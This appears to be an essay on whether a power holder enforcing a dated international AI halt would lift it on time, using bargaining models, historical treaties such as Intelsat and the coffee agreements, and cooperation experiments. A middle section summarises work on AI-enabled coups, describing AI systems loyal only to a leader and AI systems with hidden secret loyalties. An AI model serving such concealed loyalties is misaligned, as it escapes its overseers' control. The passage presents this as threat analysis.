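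The power holder can also avoid sending a clear signal. Fearon notes that elected rulers often undermine democracy gradually, by banning an opponent or pressuring a broadcaster, with no single step large enough to set off a revolt. Similarly, the power holder could extend the halt for 90 days to finish an inspection, and then for another 90.

Independent monitors can make gradual cheating easier to see. Fearon cites a study which found that in the first round of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the incumbent received almost 6% less of the vote on average at polling stations with observers. But when monitoring groups disagree, people are again unsure whether to act.

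### England after 1688

North and Weingast argue that institutions made the ruler's promises believable in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and that reputation alone had seldom been enough. Kings had a reason to repay their debts if they wanted to borrow again, but they cared much less about future loans when they were fighting for survival. European rulers often defaulted under the strain of major wars. A power holder that thought its survival depended on staying ahead in AI might care just as little about its reputation.

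After James II lost the throne in 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans or raise taxes, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. In return for these limits on the Crown, Parliament agreed to fund the government properly, which let the new king, William III, fight a major war against France. Breaking the bargain would have put that funding at risk, and also his throne, since Parliament's side had already removed two kings and the settlement set out what would justify removing another.

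Lenders seem to have noticed. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, dispute how much the institutions contributed. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

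Both accounts fit with cheap borrowing by the 1730s, but a restrained actor offered a five-year halt cannot wait 40 years to see whether a new institution works. Even if a council with a veto over extensions deserved as much trust as Parliament eventually earned, the actor could reasonably doubt it in 2027.

*1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that the revolution left Parliament itself unchecked. The state's tax take rose from 1.2–2.4% of national income under the Stuart kings to 8–10% afterwards. Parliament represented people with wealth to lend, while most men outside the propertied classes could not vote. A council of great powers could similarly keep its promises to its own members and extend the halt for everyone else.

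### A power holder that needs nobody

The English bargain held partly because the king needed money that Parliament could withhold. Rulers who found another source of funds were less reliable. North and Weingast recount that Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. They also think the opposition to the Stuarts would probably have failed against a Crown with a standing army like those of France and Spain.

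Advanced AI might give someone in power an income and an army that depend on hardly anyone. Today even dictators need people to fight for them and run the government, as a summary of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out. The report argues that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. Wiblin's 2025 interview with Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, extends the argument to economic production. Workers would then have less to gain by striking, and a government that owned the automated industries would depend less on taxpayers.

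Forethought is writing about AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to use such systems to stage a coup. Many of the same people would probably run an AI halt or advise those who did.

In Fearon's model, AI of this kind would raise k, the number of protesters needed to depose the ruler, above the number of citizens. A missed date would be just as visible, and everyone might agree that the power holder had broken its word, but they would have no effective way to punish it. In the earlier example, extending the halt gained the power holder 20, and the threat of losing 50 could deter it. If AI systems cut that possible loss to 15, the power holder would extend the halt even if it knew that others would resist.

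Forethought also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A power holder's officials might believe for years that they could block an extension, then find out in 2032 that the army's AI systems obeyed someone else.

All this is a forecast, and a government could remain partly dependent on people, for example if it still needs foreign chip factories or engineers who could walk out. If the cap applies to the power holder too, its AI systems should take longer to replace its soldiers and workers. A power holder that exempts itself might need those people in 2027, when it makes the promise, but not in 2032, when it has to keep it.

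### Other states in place of revolt

A power holder that has nothing to fear from its own people may still fear other states. Those states have their own armies, and some have nuclear weapons or make components essential to the chip industry. There are also few of them, which makes coordination easier. Fearon suggests that a small number of organised groups can share information and make their protests visible in ways scattered individuals cannot. Twenty governments could agree in 2027 that, if the halt was still in force on 2 January 2032, they would all stop shipping components to the power holder and resume their own AI work.

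The restrained states might not carry out a joint challenge to the power holder. A citizen rarely benefits when the government mistreats a neighbour, but a state may be glad to see its rival held back for longer. In Weingast's model, the group that has been spared joins the challenge because it fears being next. A state that has already restarted its AI programme may soon feel too strong to worry about that. The power holder also knows the date, and can spend the months before it offering some states an early restart in exchange for staying out of the challenge. Setting the same restart date for every state makes such deals easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

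Resistance by states could also lead to war. A government might put up with another year of the halt rather than risk war, and the power holder could then ask for one more year.

Other states may also lose their ability to resist before the date arrives, as they do in *AGI and World Government* once the leading project has a complete lead. If the power holder's AI systems could disable foreign arsenals and replace imported components, foreign governments would have no more leverage over it than its own citizens do. Coordination by states could therefore replace revolt only against a power holder that no longer depends on its own people but is still vulnerable to its rivals.

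A middle-sized state under an imposed halt could not respond alone if the end date were missed. It would need partners that were still strong enough to act in 2032 and that the power holder had not bought off.

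## Bargaining over a temporary concession

An end date affects the bargaining over a halt as well as what happens when the halt expires. A government asked to give something up for five years has less reason to fight over the terms than one asked to give it up permanently, because bad terms would do it less harm. A dated halt should therefore be quicker to agree. Whether it is also safe to accept depends on what the parties will be able to do to each other once it ends.

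### Holding out for better terms

Many scholars of international relations had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, since each then has more to lose if the other retaliates against cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) pointed out that caring about the future also makes states bargain harder. Two states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and there are usually several that both would prefer to no deal. Two rivals might agree that they need a halt but disagree about where to cap computing power. A cap at the leader's current level would protect its lead, while a lower one would make it retire its best models.

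In Fearon's model, one state prefers deal x and the other prefers deal y. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one does. If the deal lasts forever, getting the better version has a present value of (x − y)/r, where r is the discount rate. This value is larger when the states are more patient. Patience also makes a month's delay matter less, so both sides hold out longer.

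If the two sides don't settle at once, the average wait is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses per year without an agreement. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse deal is worth nothing, each side loses 5 a year without an agreement, and both discount the future at 10%. The average wait is a year, and they have about a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. At a discount rate of 5%, the average wait doubles to two years.

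Fearon finds that states also settle sooner, on average, when they can benefit from cooperation only for a limited time. In an adaptation of his example, the deal lasts five years from signature and neither side gains or loses anything afterwards. The end date cuts the average wait for a deal from a year to just under five months at a discount rate of 10%, and from two years to just over five months at 5%. It therefore saves the most time when the parties are patient, as great powers may well be.

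The model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can usually offer something in between. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make such offers and know each other's position, the standard models predict immediate agreement whatever the discount rate. Long standoffs can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to show that it does not urgently need one. Governments negotiating over AI would probably be very unsure of each other's need for a deal.

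States that expect nobody to enforce a deal have no reason to bargain seriously, since they can accept the terms and then ignore them. A government that accepts a five-year halt surprisingly quickly might therefore be planning to evade it.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested the prediction on a random sample of international agreements. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. But negotiators choose the term, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of problem for which they choose short terms.

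### Treaties with end dates

End dates are common in international law. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, made between 1925 and 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half had a limited term. According to her book on the same project, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

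Koremenos explains the use of end dates mainly by uncertainty. States can't foresee how the gains from a deal will shift, and an end date protects them from being stuck with bad terms. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states use end dates more when the future is harder to predict and when they are more averse to risk. The first condition applies to an AI halt, because it is very hard to predict what AI will be able to do in five years.

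Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Quotas also determined votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose output was growing fast wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos also thinks it likely that the United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would have refused an agreement with no end date.

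On this view, a short commitment can be more reliable than a permanent one. A state that would break a permanent deal as soon as its position changed may keep a short deal to the end, because it expects to get better terms soon. Permanent treaties can also require very little. Koremenos contrasts the coffee agreements with human rights treaties that last indefinitely but are too vague to require many changes in behaviour.

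The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, set after countries including Italy and West Germany objected to an unlimited one. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

This record might not reassure a restrained actor, because states often followed one dated agreement with another, or with a whole series. Unlike the coffee exporters, who wanted the next agreement, a government waiting to restart its AI programme wants the current one to end. The exporters had also joined voluntarily, without the threat of bombing that a restrained government could face.

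### Intelsat

In Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system, a powerful state accepted a temporary advantage and then gave it up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts the history, and the philosopher William MacAskill has modelled a draft AI treaty on Intelsat.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the system, and the United States started with 60.1% because it used international telephone lines the most. New members could reduce its share, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

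The allies had some protection because the United States needed a further 12.5% of the votes on fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

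In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Under the interim agreement, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. The parties aimed to have the permanent arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

The 1970 date was only a target, closer to a review date than to a fixed end date. Had the talks failed, the interim agreement would have stayed in force until permanent arrangements replaced it, and the United States would have kept its majority, so delay favoured the stronger party.

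The parties missed the target by three years. The committee reported on time, in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February, but it had so many competing proposals that it set up another committee to narrow them down. A second conference met in early 1970, after the target had passed. Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed.

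The United States lost a lot in these talks. The permanent agreements capped its share of the vote at 40%, however much it used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) created an assembly in which each country had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep out.

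The United States had several reasons to go along with this. It had the technology and money to launch satellites alone, but a global network also needed ground stations in other countries, which had to build them or let Americans do so. It also needed an international body, in which each nation had one vote, to reserve radio frequencies for use in space. And the United States wanted the system partly to win friends in the Cold War, which would have been difficult after breaking a promise to its closest allies.

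By the time the United States gave up control, it had also got most of what it wanted. American officials cared most about the early choice of technology, and they secured satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited poorer countries because they needed simpler ground stations. The system covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The allies also stood to gain from waiting. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s, but realised that they lacked the technology. But everyone thought the American lead would shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 and expect to bargain from a stronger position later. American negotiators saw this too, so they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

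A country that accepts an AI halt may instead expect its dominance to grow. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade long-term influence for early control if this is true of its position in AI. The United States does depend on other countries more for AI than it did for satellites, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines needed to produce them. Those countries could lose leverage if the United States builds up its own chip industry, or once it has enough chips.

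Intelsat's smaller members also gave up much less than a halted state would. While they waited for better terms, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's technical information, whereas a state under an AI halt would wait without the technology.

### When a temporary concession has lasting effects

The coffee and Intelsat agreements were safe for the weaker parties partly because they expected to grow stronger while the agreements lasted. A temporary concession is far more dangerous if it makes the other side stronger.

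International relations scholars call one version of this the relative-gains problem. A state turns down a deal that would benefit it because its partner would gain more and might later use the extra strength to threaten or exploit it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He finds little evidence that such fears explain the trade disputes he reviews, in which governments mostly seem to have held out for a better deal. The fear is more plausible with AI, because the same technology could give a rival better weapons and cyberattacks.

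Fearon examined the underlying problem in *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and whichever holds more of it is more likely to win a war. A state that gives up a little land becomes a little weaker, so its rival can soon demand more. If military strength changes smoothly with territory, the state may keep conceding without ever fighting, because no single loss is worth a war. But if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply, the state that holds it may fight at once, because nothing would hold its rival to a promise to stop after getting the pass.

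A halt that the power holder keeps extending by 90 days resembles a series of small concessions, each of which shifts little bargaining power. A five-year halt that stops only one side while AI is progressing very fast may be more like ceding a strategic mountain pass, a single concession that shifts a lot of power at once.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. When a state expects to be much weaker in a few years, its rival can offer it generous terms today, but the rival can hand over only so much at once and can't commit to staying generous once it is stronger. If the coming shift is large enough, nothing the rival can offer now makes up for it, and the declining state does better to fight before it weakens.

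A power holder can keep its promise to lift a halt on time and still use any advantage it gained during the halt.

### One-sided and symmetrical halts

Suppose in January 2027 one country is a year ahead of another in AI and demands that the follower stop for five years. The leader keeps its research staff, chips and best models, and continues its research. If it advances at its old pace and the follower restarts from where it stopped, the leader will be six years ahead in January 2032. The follower might narrow the gap by copying the leader. But the gap could also be wider, because the leader can use its models to speed up research and some of the follower's best researchers may have left.

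The leader then lifts the halt on the promised day. The follower is free to train advanced models again, but it has lost position: its chips are five years old, it has fewer specialists, and its companies' customers have moved to the leader's products.

The follower may also find it harder to refuse the leader's next demand. In the acceptance calculation, the baseline follower loses 100 units by resisting in 2027 and discounts the future at 5%. Suppose the leader can do far more damage by 2032, so that the follower would lose 180 units by resisting then. The leader could end the halt on time and immediately demand another one, and the follower would have to accept any terms under which it lost less than 180 units.

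A loss of 180 in 2032, discounted to 2027, is about 140. The follower also loses 44 during the first halt, so if it expects the worst, it stands to lose about 184 by accepting and only 100 by resisting. It would resist even if it lost nothing in the first five years, because the later loss alone exceeds 100.

Now suppose both countries stop. If the leader is still only a year ahead in 2032, the follower might still lose 100 by resisting a new demand, which is 78 when discounted to 2027. The follower should also lose less from the halt itself, because the leader is not pulling away. If it loses 4 units a year instead of 10, the discounted total over five years is about 18. Its worst case is then a loss of 96, so it narrowly accepts.

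Both cases assume that the leader takes everything it can get in 2032. A leader that needed the follower's components, or worried about how other states would react, would probably take less, but the follower can't be sure of that five years ahead.

A halt with the same rules for both countries can still affect them differently. If it stops only the training of more capable models, the leader can keep using its better existing models to design chips or improve algorithms, and its lead may grow. If the follower can steal or copy what the leader already knows, the lead may shrink. Each side will probably suspect that the halt favours the other.

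Lopsided terms also make cheating more likely. In the 1998 model, the side with the worse deal loses less if cooperation collapses, so it has more reason to break the rules. If the leader bargains hard for a halt that preserves its advantage, the follower may break it before the term ends.

### Cheating before a known end

In Fearon's model, a state keeps a deal because it would lose future cooperation by cheating. As the deal nears its end, the state has less future cooperation to lose.

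His bargaining example can show when cheating becomes worthwhile. Each side loses 5 a year if cooperation collapses, and the side with the worse deal gets nothing from complying. Suppose cheating is worth 6 a year until the other side discovers it, which takes six months. If the side with the worse deal cheats, it gains 3, then loses 5 a year until the agreement's original end date. Ignoring discounting, cheating is worthwhile for that side once less than about 13 months remain, and for the side with the better deal in the last 11 months. If inspectors could detect cheating within a month, both periods would shrink to about two months.

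The problem can spread backwards from the final year. If each side expects the other to cheat that year, behaving well beforehand can't protect cooperation during it. The deal then effectively ends when the final year starts, so each side has a reason to cheat shortly before that too. The same argument applies to each earlier period, until neither side has a reason to comply even on the first day. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and say that cooperation unravels.

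Fearon attached little importance to this result. He noted that small changes to the game can remove it, for instance if the players don't all know when the last period will be. But a fixed end date is meant to ensure that everyone does know. This shared knowledge could help restrained states act together on 2 January 2032, but it also lets each of them work out when cheating becomes worthwhile.

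### What happens in experiments

Laboratory experiments suggest that people stop cooperating before a known end, but usually only shortly before it. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Students at New York University played either four or eight rounds with the same partner, knowing how many there would be. They then changed partners and started again, for 20 or 30 games in all.

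Each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator earned 5. Each student played only one version and one length.

Embrey and colleagues also calculated how confident a player must be in the other for cooperation to be worth trying. They compared always defecting with cooperating until somebody defects. The second strategy earns at least as much as the first if the chance that the partner is also using it is at least ℓ/((H − 1) + ℓ − g), where H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from being betrayed. Both g and ℓ are expressed as multiples of the gain from mutual cooperation. The table applies this formula to the four versions and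 gives the cooperation rates in games 16 to 30, when the students had had some practice.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

Strict backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round of any version. That prediction was right for the last round but badly wrong for the first, especially in the easy eight-round game. There, first-round cooperation rose with practice, from 79.7% in the first 15 games to 88.2% in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9.0% to 3.0%. Most students learned to cooperate up to some point and then defect.

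Cooperation broke down earlier as the students gained experience. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which it most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Cooperation fell sharply after six rounds in the early games, and after four or five in the later ones. Embrey and colleagues then used each student's behaviour to simulate many more games. Cooperation kept declining slowly, but some remained in the early rounds even after 1,000 games.

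More rounds seem to increase cooperation mainly because they make successful cooperation worth more, while a player who stops cooperating after one betrayal can still be betrayed only once. The two middle rows of the table support this explanation over the possibility that people find it hard to reason backwards through eight rounds. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them.

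Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. In every version with eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation was more common at the end of the experiment than at the beginning. Last-round cooperation usually fell to 7% or less, although in two versions about a quarter of the players still cooperated.

A halt differs from these games in ways that could make the collapse come later or earlier. Governments would go through a given halt only once, so they couldn't learn when to defect from 30 repetitions. They would also have other dealings with each other after the end date, whereas the students moved on to a new partner. But governments employ advisers who can work out the logic of a known end without practice.

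After every round, the students also saw what their partner had done. In a halt, the nearest equivalent of a round is the time it takes to detect cheating and respond. If that takes six months, a five-year halt has about ten rounds; if it takes one month, the halt has about sixty. Good inspection therefore makes a halt more like the long games, in which most people cooperated at the start.

Developers may also gain more by cheating in the final months of a halt than earlier, whereas in the experiments, defecting in round eight gained a player no more than defecting in round two. A developer that secretly resumed training six months before a halt ended would have a six-month lead when others restarted. Its rivals would have little time to detect the violation, and after the halt it could claim that it had trained the new model legally.

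### What a shorter term costs

A shorter halt is easier to agree on, but cheating is tempting for a larger share of it, because the period at the end when parties would gain by cheating stays about the same length. In the example with slow detection, that period is the last 13 months, which is just over a fifth of a five-year halt but more than half of a two-year halt. In the bargaining model with a 10% discount rate, shortening the halt from five years to two would cut the average wait for a signature from about five months to about two. Signing three months sooner would be a small gain if the parties might then keep the halt for only 11 months.

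Faster detection makes short halts more practical. If inspectors can find a cheat within a month, cheating is tempting for less than a tenth of a two-year term. A coalition that offers a short halt therefore needs better inspectors than one that offers a long halt, and has less time to train them.

The parties can also give each other something to lose after the end date, such as trade or access to chips. Coffee exporters had a reason to respect their quotas in the last year of an agreement if they wanted good terms in the next one. But with an AI halt, the next agreement might be another halt. A government certain that the halt will end on 1 January 2032 has little to lose by starting work in autumn 2031. If it thinks cheating would lead to an extension, it has more reason to comply in the final months, but it also had less reason to sign.

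Some early cheating will look like ordinary preparation. A developer allowed to get a data centre ready for the restart could install its chips in 2031 and claim it was only testing them. Inspectors would have to check such claims most carefully in the final year, when many of them would be looking for other jobs.

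## Why a power holder may not keep the date

As the end of a halt approaches, the power holder may be tempted to break the agreement too, by keeping the halt in force. Restrained actors that expect the halt to continue whatever they do have little reason to comply in the meantime. As Schelling explained in his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, a threat works only if obeying it keeps people safe. He sometimes gave his children a vague warning that bad behaviour would make him angry. One child was starting to take the warning seriously when another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", and it lost its force.

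Some of a power holder's promises become more credible over time. If it has promised not to bomb the data centres of governments that comply, each month without such a bombing is a little more evidence that it meant it. There is no such evidence for its promise to keep to the end date of 1 January 2032 until that day arrives.

Schelling also warned that a state may change its aims partway through a coercive campaign, because the campaign itself leads to surprises. A power holder that asks for five years in 2027 may want exactly five years at the time, but by 2032 want fifteen.

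### Power and restraint in a survey experiment

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested their theory of assurances on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2025. China's leader demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. He says he looks forward to peaceful relations afterwards, but threatens "more active measures" if Washington refuses. The adviser's experts take the threat to mean that China would harass American patrols to drive them out of nearby waters.

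The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it. Respondents then chose a reply to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it even if the conflict killed more than 100 Americans. They also rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave in.

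| | Effect of a stronger China | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Respondents trusted China's assurance less and believed its threat more when China was stronger, as the theory predicted. Greater power still reduced resistance overall, because the more believable threat outweighed the less believable assurance. A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without making the threat less believable. The record helped a strong China about as much as a weak one.

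These effects are modest. Considered separately, China's power accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how much respondents trusted the assurance, and its record accounted for about 2%.

The respondents were also members of the public, not leaders. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to think further ahead and therefore worry more about later demands. As a partial check, they reran the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced resistance about 1.5 times as much as in the full sample, while power had no clear effect. That fits the researchers' expectation, but the group is small, and these respondents weren't leaders either.

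Whether more power would reduce resistance to an AI halt depends partly on how believable the power holder's threat to punish defiance already is. The typical survey respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could make that threat much more convincing. If everyone already believes the threat, more power adds little to it but can still weaken the power holder's assurance. A power holder with a large lead in AI may well be in this position.

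The Chinese promise in the scenario had no end date, so the experiment can't show whether adding one would have helped. It does suggest that a power holder would benefit from a history of keeping similar promises. But no state has ended an enforced AI halt on time, so the power holder would have to rely on its record in trade or arms control.

If a power holder is growing stronger, even a good record may be weak evidence that it will keep the date. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states with hostile aims often cooperate because others constrain them, so how they behave under constraint is a poor guide to how they will behave without it. For example, a coalition might lift some chip controls on schedule in 2028, when it still needs other countries' factories, but it might not need them by 2032.

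### Why a weak state might fight anyway

States usually make coercive demands of much weaker opponents, and the opponents often refuse. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that they refuse because giving in would damage their reputation and might invite further demands. The stronger side could compensate them by offering a payment or asking for less, but Sechser argues that its strength makes it more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little. His example is Finland, which in 1939 fought the far stronger Soviet Union instead of accepting its demands.

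*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018), a later study of more than 200 coercive threats, found that coercers succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make new challenges. This supports the idea that targets consider future demands as well as the current one. A government facing an AI halt has good reason to do so, because a coalition that can stop its AI programme can probably make it do other things too.

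Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the refusals. The weak state may refuse because it expects further demands whatever it does, so conceding gains it nothing, rather than because it wants to look tough. In a halt, a payment or a face-saving clause might win over a government that worries about looking weak. If the government instead expects the halt to become permanent, the power holder has to make the end date more believable or compensate it for the decades after that date as well.

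Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, doubts that weak assurances explain war well. In his model, two states bargain twice, and the stronger one may toughen its terms in the second round if the weaker one reveals weakness in the first. The weaker state foresees this and demands more at the start, and the two can still reach a deal. In the acceptance calculation, if the baseline state sees only a 50% chance that the end date will be kept, it expects to lose 122 from a halt and 100 from resisting. A payment of 22 in 2027 would close the gap, even if the state still didn't trust the date.

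But the payment would have to be something the power holder could hand over early without defeating the purpose of the halt. Money would qualify, but a shipment of advanced chips might not. Debs also cites a model by Fearon and Jin, which implies that untrustworthy assurances cause war when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, but not when they are unsure only of each other's resolve. Rivals in AI may be very unsure of each other's capabilities because much of the work happens inside data centres.

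Debs still thinks an imbalance of power can lead to war, but for a different reason. The stronger state may prefer to crush its opponent because it would then never have to make concessions again. A power holder that thinks this way would have little interest in offering a credible end date.

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus argue that states usually prefer a range of possible deals to war, and can bargain within that range using threats alone. Assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, either because the states place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting between them. An AI halt could meet both conditions. If the first country to build superintelligence gains control over everyone else, a guaranteed second place may be worth very little. A halt that binds only one side also shifts power towards the other.

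Summarising the conditions for assurances, Yoder adds that the target must be unsure how ambitious the other side is, and that the other side must not be so ambitious that it would rather fight than limit its aims. An end date would therefore do little for a power holder that has openly declared that it intends to rule for ever, or for one that everyone already trusts. It is most useful to a power holder whose rivals are unsure of its intentions.

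### The assurance dilemma

Strong states have achieved what they wanted from coercive threats only 36% of the time, according to a figure cited in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Pauly blames part of this record on the assurance dilemma, which he first set out in a 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. In this dilemma, the steps that make a state's threat believable also make it harder to believe that the state will hold back once the target complies.

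The tools for enforcing an AI halt make its end date harder to believe. A power holder that can disable foreign chips remotely can make a very believable threat in 2027, but it will probably still have that ability in 2032, when it has promised to stop using it. Removing the tools early would make the promise more believable but also make the halt easier to defy.

Some coercers are insincere from the start and use negotiations as cover while they prepare to attack. Pauly is at least as interested in sincere coercers who lose control of the decision. In 1757 a British garrison of 2,300 men surrendered Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, on terms agreed with a French general. France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, and felt that the terms cheated them of it. They attacked the retreating British and caused dozens of casualties. On Pauly's account the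 French had not planned the attack, but their promise of safety still failed to protect the British.

A coalition enforcing an AI halt could lose control in a similar way. Nine of its ten members might let the halt lapse on time, while the tenth, which makes a component that every advanced chip needs, refuses to resume exports. A single government can also be divided. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, and it could do the same to a president who had promised to end an AI halt.

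A sincere power holder may also change its mind because of what it learns. For five years its inspectors would examine the restrained state's chips and code and interview its researchers. If they found a far more advanced programme than anyone had expected, leaders who had meant to end the halt on time might decide that five years was too short. A state that foresees this will want to hide whatever the power holder doesn't already know, which makes inspection harder.

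Even so, Pauly's research suggests that states often take a chance on imperfect assurances. He counts 21 attempts to use economic or military threats against nuclear weapons programmes, of which 15 (71%) won some concession, compared with an average success rate of about 35% for coercion in other areas. Some concessions were partial or temporary, and some coercers later broke their word, but the targets had thought the bargain worth the risk. Pauly notes that targets accept a greater risk of betrayal when the threatened punishment is worse, as the baseline state does in the acceptance calculation.

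*Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on American policy, examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI against them. The paper concludes that this would be hard if rivals were very confident both that the United States would gain such an advantage and that it would want to use it against them. If they were less sure, partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. So a power holder may do better to offer its end date early, while rivals still doubt that it will gain such an advantage.

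### When extending the halt pays

On the end date, a power holder that cares only about its own interests will extend the halt if it expects to gain more than it loses. This is the case when G > pL, where G is the value of continued control, p is the chance that others punish an extension, and L is what the power holder loses if they do.

All three quantities change with the size of the power holder's lead. The table uses invented numbers, and its one-year case has the same gain of 20 and penalty of 50 as the earlier example of a power holder tempted to extend.

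| Lead on the end date | G | p | L | Expected penalty, pL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 80% | 50 | 40 | Lets the halt lapse |
| Three years | 30 | 50% | 40 | 20 | Extends |
| Complete | 10 | 10% | 15 | 1.5 | Extends |

With a one-year lead, the power holder still needs its trading partners and would lose a lot if they turned against it. With a three-year lead, some governments don't resist because they doubt it would work. Once the lead is complete, hardly anyone dares to resist, and those who do can't cause much damage.

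G doesn't necessarily keep rising with the lead. A completely dominant power holder has less to fear from a rival's restart, because the rival can no longer catch up. In the table, its gain from extending drops from 30 to 10. But the expected penalty drops much further, so even a mild preference for staying in control is enough to make it extend. At that point, restrained actors depend almost entirely on the power holder's wish to keep its word.

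A government deciding in 2027 doesn't know how large the lead will be in 2032. If it puts the chances of the three cases at 50%, 30% and 20%, then q, the probability that the halt ends on time, is 0.5. The baseline state needs q to be at least 0.64, so it resists. If the cap also bound the power holder, and this raised the chance of the one-year case to 80%, q would rise to 0.8 and the state would accept. Changing the terms of the halt can therefore make the date more credible than any wording about the date can.

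Part of L is the power holder's reputation. Finke points out that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but is uncertain whether they will.

The restrained state may also become less able to punish the power holder for missing the date. Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, made a trade deal with Washington in 1876, and its sugar growers came to rely on American buyers. Pauly recounts that the United States used this dependence in the renewal talks to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. During an AI halt, a state might run its hospitals and banks on models rented from the power holder. That would make the halt easier to bear, but by 2032 the state might depend too heavily on its supplier to risk a dispute.

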